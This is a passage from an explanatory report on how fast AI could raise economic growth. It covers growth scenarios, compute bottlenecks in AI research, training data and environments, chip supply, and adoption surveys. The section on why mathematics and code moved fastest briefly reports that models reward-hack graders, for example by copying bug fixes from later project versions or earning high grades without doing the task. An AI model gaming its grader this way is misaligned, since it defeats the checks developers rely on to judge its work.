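| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues estimate the first two shares at 14% and 10% for mid-2026, so people do about 1.4% of the economy's tasks with AI. That share would have to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, ninefold to reach the substantial one, and threefold to reach the modest one.

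The extreme scenario also requires the capital stock to be 56% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. This extra capital contributes more to the additional GDP than the productivity gains do. Korinek and colleagues justify the fast build-up by noting that much of the capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance globally and install in a year or two.

These scenarios do not describe an explosion in the sense of the growth models. They cover only office and professional work, which employs 62% of American workers, and leave out advances in robotics. Growth reaches 15.4% because AI spreads through much of that work within a few years, and it would have to slow once that spread was complete, unless AI then spread to physical work. The 32% gain is within the 19% to 78% range that the weak-links formula gives for making all such work free, but the scenario reaches it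 unusually fast.

AI that speeds up research adds little to these numbers. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, partly because laboratories still have to do physical work. The model also leaves out the effect of better research on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues instead choose how fast AI improves, and write that this rate in effect includes any gains from AI improving itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version for general readers, states that the extreme scenario would likely need both self-improving AI and quick adoption. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

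Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme one.

### Why Moll and Imas expect less

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. They still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they don't present their 4–5% baseline as a forecast. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers, because there is no longer a fixed supply of labour to hold output back. But they argue that explosive growth in the real economy needs five things to happen together:

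- Firms automate quickly, and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-assisted cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition on spending restates the weak-links argument in terms of what people buy. GDP growth is the average growth across all goods, weighted by what people spend on each. If people spend a third of their income on machine-made goods, and the output of those goods grows 30% a year, they add ten percentage points to GDP growth. If the goods become so cheap that people spend only 5% of their income on them, the same 30% adds one and a half points. People then spend the rest on whatever machines can't fully produce, such as messy jobs, services they want from another person,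 and goods that depend on scarce physical inputs.

The condition on buyers matters in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where GDP is 32% higher than without AI but total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, and unless they buy or invest almost all of the extra output, factories have no reason to produce it. Korinek and colleagues leave this problem out of their model but acknowledge that job losses could depress demand. AI also differs in this way from a million new workers, who would spend their wages.

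Moll and Imas overstate the case when they write that all five conditions have to hold. In Anthropic's model, growth reaches 15.4% with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy, and cyberattacks would have to be enormously destructive to take several percentage points off growth every year. Fast automation and continued spending are more necessary. The 21-fold rise is a good reason to doubt that automation will be fast enough, since people would have to change how they do nearly a third of the economy's work before 2030.

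Moll has also bet money that American GDP per person won't grow 15% or more in any year through 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario would be just high enough for him to lose.

Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where change really is fast. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. These explanations may be right, but they don't bear on whether AI research itself could speed up, which doesn't depend on hospitals or builders.

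### Research with a fixed supply of chips

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the modern version of the argument, an AI company uses its AI to find better algorithms. These make the AI more capable or cheaper to run, so the company has more and better AI researchers on the same chips. The AI's capabilities could in principle improve through several such rounds before the rest of the economy had adopted the results of the first.

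Computing may then become the scarce input again, because researchers need it to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows total research effort as research labour grows and computing stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally and starting at one unit.

| Research labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
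|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 30 |

The column for σ = 0.5 levels off at 2 because even an unlimited supply of one task can only double output. When σ = 2, output can grow without limit.

More researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better, and learn from small experiments what others would need large ones to find out. But somebody eventually has to test an idea at full size. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that if computing power limits the number of experiments, a laboratory will run only the most promising ones. AI researchers whose ideas are no better than those of the best people would then add nothing, and the laboratory should run no copies of them.

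This leaves out all the work of writing, running and fixing experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought running copies of its AI was worth taking chips away from experiments.

### Why two estimates point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies. They used data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had fewer than 30 observations, each covering one company in one year.

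If a company is trying to keep its costs down, it will use more computing for each researcher as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it does so reveals σ:

log(computing per researcher) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing) + a constant

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

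The same history can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same number of researchers for several years, while wages double and the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was. Over that time, its largest training run and its research computing both grow 1,000-fold.

- Measured in computing, researchers have become 20 times as expensive as before, and the laboratory has responded by using 1,000 times as much computing for each of them. That is a strong response, with σ = log 1,000 ÷ log 20, or about 2.3.
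- Measured in full-size experiments, each one needs 1,000 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. Researchers have become 50 times cheaper relative to experiments, but the laboratory still runs the same number of experiments for each researcher. It hasn't responded to the price at all, so σ is 0.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. That is below 1, so computing would limit progress after all.

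Which description is better depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The evidence from transformers is mixed. Their advantage over LSTMs already showed in small training runs, but many later improvements were about making it possible to run very large models at all.

Whitfill and Wu also set out what σ means for an explosion. Let A now be the quality of AI algorithms, and F the research effort from computing and labour together:

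yearly improvement in A = A^φ × F^λ

λ is at most 1, and lower if many researchers working at once duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to A.

- If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in step with A as well. The yearly improvement is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and progress explodes if φ + λ is above 1.
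- If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ alone is above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Researchers usually combine φ and λ into one number, the returns to software research, which has to be above 1 in the first case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 to 1.3 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. So the loop may or may not sustain itself, even if computing is no obstacle.

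### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research effort and ask what has to be true at a given moment. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of people and chips stays the same. Three effects multiply together:

returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

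They estimate the first term at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have grown about threefold a year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, so the condition holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

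They have only a rough figure for the middle term. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken about a twelvefold gain.

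People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research, so 9% is likely too high as an average. But the gains have been growing, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones.

The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that AI software improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still grow threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs, such as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding AI, would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but may become so soon. The numbers are too uncertain to support a much firmer conclusion.

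They also describe ways in which an acceleration could happen and then stop, or matter less than people expect:

- AI may get very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without improving much at work that is harder to check. In that case AI research would accelerate and the economy might not.
- AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a model needs. If a training run needs two processes, and AI makes one of them almost free, the cost of the other still sets the total.
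- Some algorithms are already near their limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Over a longer period, the supply of chips wouldn't stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the AI better. Cunningham and colleagues add these feedback loops to their condition, which makes it easier to meet. But testing it would require estimates of five more elasticities, including how much a more capable AI raises output, for which there is little direct evidence.

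### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Most models of the loop treat the quality and number of AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates an AI's efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

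AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

Each condition compares a growth rate with the growth of research inputs, and has to come out above 1. For efficiency, using continuous growth rates per year:

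0.92 (efficiency) ÷ 0.86 (research staff) = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He puts capability at 3.45, counting only the growth that comes from better software.

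So he expects efficiency to be the limit. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

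The capability figure is probably too high. Six doublings of task length take a little over two years, and if each one automated 60% of the remaining work, people would be left with less than half a per cent of AI research. METR's tasks have a definite end and a result that can be checked, but deciding which line of research should get next year's chips may be hard for reasons other than length.

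As Tadepalli points out, the model also counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they need for experiments. If the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, progress would stall for lack of experiments even if both of his conditions held.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

It is hard to tell from past spending which of the two estimates is right, because wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together. A company could test them by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing how much each team improved its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive. They suggest lowering the cost by using AI agents in place of extra people. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,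 twice the computing, or both.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change to tell a low σ from a high one. In the table of research effort above, it gives 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and 1.5 at σ = 2, a gap that would be easy to miss among a few dozen teams. Ten times the labour gives 1.8 and 4.3. A company couldn't hire ten times as many researchers for some of its teams, but it could give those teams ten times as many AI agents, as long as it didn't take the chips to run them from the experiments it was trying to measure.

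The teams would also need to work on models of different sizes. If extra agents help as much on a large model as on a small one, given the same computing for experiments, Whitfill and Wu's baseline is closer to the truth. If they help less as the model grows, research needs ever more computing to keep going.

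## What limits more capable AI now

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence on what limits AI's abilities is what developers buy and how much they pay for it. If an input is scarce, its price should rise, developers should pay a lot to get more of it, and companies with little of it should fall behind.

### Text, and what has stood in for it

Language models first learn by predicting words in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up the high-quality text before 2026 and the low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Much the same team revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected developers to use it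 up between 2026 and 2032. The new estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for training on the same text more than once.

The stock could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI says, but this matters less than it seems. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and DeepMind's rule is that the model and its text should grow in equal proportion. Text use should therefore grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by:

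log 10 ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 3 years

If developers ran out of new text, they could still train larger models, but each extra chip would help less because they could use it only to make the model bigger or to train on the same text more times.

AI models can write some of the missing text themselves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists generating data among the ways AI companies use their research computing power. Every company except the leader can also learn from a better model. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

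Practice is a more important substitute. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a software project or a replica of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments, and most who gave a price said a task costs $200 to $2,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task.

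The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and the computing to train on them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion. A badly made task therefore wastes the money spent on training as well as its purchase price.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that it isn't very hard to find experts to write tasks, but it is hard to manage them and check their work, partly because some contractors have a language model write the tasks. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If a model fails every attempt or passes every attempt, there is no difference between attempts to learn from, so developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Some discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, so developers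 have to keep buying harder tasks as models improve.

Developers treat training data and environments as valuable. An exclusive deal for an environment costs four or five times as much as a shared one. Scale AI, a contractor that supplied training data, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several laboratories stopped buying from it because, according to SemiAnalysis, they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most.

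### Why mathematics and code moved fastest

A maths problem with a known answer needs no environment, because a short program can check the model's answer. A coding task needs a copy of the project and a set of tests, which engineers can set up cheaply. Developers could therefore produce these tasks in large numbers before they had anything similar for other work, and OpenAI started with them when training its first reasoning models.

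AI has since produced some of its most striking results in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research.

Even in code, the grader measures only part of what people want. Many solutions pass the tests, and some are much better engineered than others. Models also cheat, for example by copying a bug fix from a later version of the project. The people who build environments call this reward hacking, and most of them told Barber and Denain that preventing it was their top concern.

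Developers have worse options for training a model on tasks without a checkable answer. They can have another model grade each attempt against a list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the task well. Or they can train the model to imitate good examples. This needs no grader, but imitation alone probably won't take a model far beyond the people or models that produced the examples.

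So we should expect AI to improve more slowly at such work, and there is some evidence that it has. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark scores, but none met the standard it sets for employees, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is only one employer's test, and the models may have lacked background knowledge that employees pick up on the job.

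The set of checkable tasks isn't fixed, though. Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, had become a major source of growth. Builders can copy a simple website for about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good replica of the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. So for work on a computer, a missing grader can often be built with enough money and care. It is harder to see how anyone would build one for choosing a research programme, because people may need years to find out whether the choice was right.

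### Computing spent on each answer

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that answer without reasoning first. The comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because companies have put most of their effort into reasoning models and might otherwise have improved the others faster.

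A company pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, but it pays for a long, reasoned answer every time someone asks a question. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this recurring cost will persist and slow AI progress. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so developers have to pay for those answers to get the benefit.

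He also thinks that more reinforcement learning is a poor way to get better results. His main evidence is an OpenAI chart of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computing on each answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the full gain through training would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much computing.

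Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but questions the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of its chart, Ord estimated the slopes from a few points, and later training methods are probably more efficient. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, the slope for a newer method was more than twice that for a standard one.

The cost of any given result also falls quickly, according to the reply. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December another model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more by then, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

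Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this more widely by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

In one example, a model released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. This 750-fold fall was much faster than the average, and the rate varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics exam and 24-fold a year on another. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of cheap models, which developers often train to imitate larger ones and which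 tend to be less reliable outside the tests.

These figures cover results that some model has already reached. A new kind of task may be very expensive when AI first manages it, and computing then limits how much of that work anyone can do. If the price falls tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 at first costs $500 two years later. So the cost Ord describes limits the newest abilities much more than older ones.

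Cheaper answers haven't reduced the demand for chips. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than costs were falling, and that even record investment wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand.

### Chips, memory and power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The DeepMind and Meta figures are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use their chips for other things.

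The leading laboratories have been adding computing faster than the world has.

| | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | about 4 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| New computing capacity sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |

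The leading AI labs can increase their computing faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they have 20%, and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will rise by a third each year and pass 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

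The size of a single data centre isn't what limits the largest training runs at present. The record in late May 2026 was about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and each one can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a company used a quarter of that speed for 100 days, the total would be:

760,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is three times the training compute of Grok 4, the model with the largest known run, and more than sixteen times that of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have put more compute into the later stages of training but was under pressure to release the model. Companies have the machines for much larger runs but prefer to use them for other work.

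Prices show that chips are scarce overall. Computing normally gets cheaper with each generation of chips, but the hourly rent for an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the rise to OpenAI and Anthropic buying all the capacity they could find. Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

Memory is even scarcer. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, describes it as a limit that is starting to bind as models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Memory accounted for 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 and 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances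 of AI*. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported in June that the price of ordinary computer memory was expected to rise another 40–50% in a single quarter.

Carollo and colleagues find that rising prices for data-centre inputs and software have raised overall American inflation, and they think some prices may climb further while demand exceeds production. Still, the supply of memory is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

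Electricity is a smaller part of the cost. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so even if the whole running cost were electricity, doubling its price would add less than $1 billion a year. It is harder to get a site with a large grid connection and permits. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers so that it doesn't have to wait for one company to prepare them all. At the cloud company CoreWeave, the time between receiving chips and putting them to work fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, so a lack of power wasn't delaying new chips for long there, at least.

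AI companies haven't run out of money either. The five largest cloud companies were on course to invest, by the third quarter of 2026, more than they earned from operations, so they increasingly depend on outside finance. Anthropic is a useful test of whether investors will provide it, because the company announced a $50 billion building plan when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since supplied for the plan.

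Larger companies back much of this debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and most of those lenders accepted 5.75% interest. Investors who lent another $4.5 billion without that promise get 8.5%, partly because they are also repaid last. A fast-growing laboratory can borrow a great deal when its suppliers share the risk, but a company with slower growth might not get the same terms.

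### How laboratories divide their chips

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of that money went on the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their research costs when they went public. The rest went on experiments, generated data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

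AI laboratories use far more computing power to work out what to train than to train it. This makes it hard to tell a shortage of ideas from a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

If ideas are hard to find but easy to copy, companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments and put more of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. If MiniMax's video models are excluded, the share of its computing that goes to final runs falls to at least 12%, close to the shares of the other two companies. Data from these three companies therefore can't settle whether the prediction holds.

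The size of the gap between leaders and followers is better evidence. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's best open model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models on tests of hacking ability. Better methods can evidently make up for having much less computing. But followers learn from the leaders which methods work, and sometimes train on their models' answers, so the leaders might not have made the same progress with a tenth of the computing.

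AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between customers and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and an earlier projection put its research computing that year at $19 billion. If both figures prove accurate, research will get less than 40% of that spending.

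Splitting computing evenly between training and answering customers can minimize the total needed for a given quality of answer. Suppose that ten times more training lets a company give equally good answers with a tenth of the computing. Using 100 units for training and 1 for answers then gives the same quality as using 10 for each, but takes 101 units instead of 20. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that the total in this case is lowest when the two are equal. If training were twice as effective at saving computing on answers, the best plan would be to use twice as much for training as for answers. This rule applies to reaching a known level of performance, but most of a laboratory's research spending goes on finding out how to reach a new one.

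The supply of research labour is growing very fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the value of the AI coding agents OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month. Agents need chips too, so whether this speeds up research depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured reliably.

### Which limits matter most

Researchers disagree about the main limit on AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling computing power the key to progress. Barber and Denain emphasise the need for varied, well-made training tasks, without which developers waste much of their extra computing power. Ord expects the gains from more computing power to weaken, which would make the lack of a new method the main limit.

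The table puts the limits in order of how strongly the 2026 evidence supports them, with the strongest at the top.

| Input | What would show that it is scarce | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Prices rise for something that usually gets cheaper | Chip rental up about 30%, memory up sharply |
| Good tasks for work that is hard to check | Models do well on tests and badly in real jobs | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
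| New methods | Progress slows while computing keeps growing | No slowdown so far |
| Power and sites | Finished chips wait for somewhere to run | Short waits at CoreWeave |
| Finance | Lenders refuse, or charge very high interest | Nearly $50 billion of debt for one company's plan |
| Public text | Progress slows when developers reach the end of it | Other training material has made up for it |

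Chips are the main limit because companies need them for experiments, training and serving customers at the same time, and are paying more for them. For particular abilities, a lack of good training tasks may matter more. For example, extra chips won't do much to improve a model's judgement about a business deal if developers can't tell which of its judgements were good.

New methods are the hardest factor to assess, because they have no market price and nobody knows what the undiscovered ones would achieve. The index has risen more than twice as fast with reasoning models as without them, so a single change can have a very large effect. Ord may be right that this change will eventually stop producing gains, but in mid-2026 Carollo and colleagues found that models were still improving steadily and, by some measures, faster than before.

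The order of these limits could change within a few years. If the leading laboratories run out of other companies' chips to take over, their computing will grow more slowly, and they will have to get more of their progress from better methods and tasks. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then, because even steady spending would keep adding chips, and each generation would still be better than the last.

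## What limits AI's economic effect now

More chips and better training tasks can make AI more capable, but they add little to the economy until people use AI for paid work. Use has grown much more slowly than ability. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, and by November 2026 the best one completed 41.3%. In roughly the same time, the share of American employees who use AI every day at work rose from 10% to 16%.

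An adoption lag, like the one factory owners had with electric motors, explains a good deal of AI's limited economic effect so far. But the same figures also fit the possibility that AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish, and that the companies holding back are judging it correctly.

### A test made of freelance jobs

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025). The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each one comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

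An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Trained human judges compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The judges agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

Most of the progress came in the second half of 2026. In July, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *AI打工大排行* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the score of the next model. American export controls had interrupted that test after 218 projects, and counting the other 22 as failures would lower the score to 14.6%. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent plays a demanding client, opens the files and sends poor work back. Claude Fable 5.2 scored the 41.3%, according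 to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reported about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a client who picked one of those models would have got acceptable work about half as often.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and projects whose results take time to judge. AI would probably do worse on the first two, so 41.3% is too high as an estimate for freelance work in general.

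A client also doesn't know in advance which 41% of projects the agent will get right. Suppose the client lets the agent try first and hires a freelancer only if the result is bad. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At that price:

median project: $150 + 59% × $200 ≈ $268, against $200 for the freelancer alone

average project: $150 + 59% × $633 ≈ $523, against $633

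The client loses money on the smaller job and saves $110 on the larger one, before counting the time spent checking the agent's work. If an attempt cost $15, the client would save about $67 on the smaller job too. Many attempts probably cost less than the $150 limit, and prices for a given level of ability have been falling about 13-fold a year, so this obstacle may not last long. These figures also depend on AI doing as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. In the July results, the time a project had taken a person was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it.

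Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own staff's tasks. No model met the standard for employees, and the best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A draft that meets two thirds of the requirements can save a lot of time, but somebody still has to find and fix the other third, so a company that adopted AI perfectly would still need its staff for work like this.

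### What the surveys count as use

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, so older and newer figures aren't directly comparable. By the new measure, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*). In December 2026 Fortune reported that the share had reached a quarter, and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

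Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. The consultancy McKinsey asks managers around the world whether AI has had any effect on their company's operating profit. The highest figure comes from research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia, who asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes their survey.

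| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | Any use in the last two weeks | About 25% |
| Four-country survey | Chief executives and finance chiefs | The firm uses AI | 69% |
| Gallup | US employees | Uses AI in own job at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | At least a few times a week | 32% |
| Gallup | US employees | Every day | 16% |
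| McKinsey | Managers worldwide | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |

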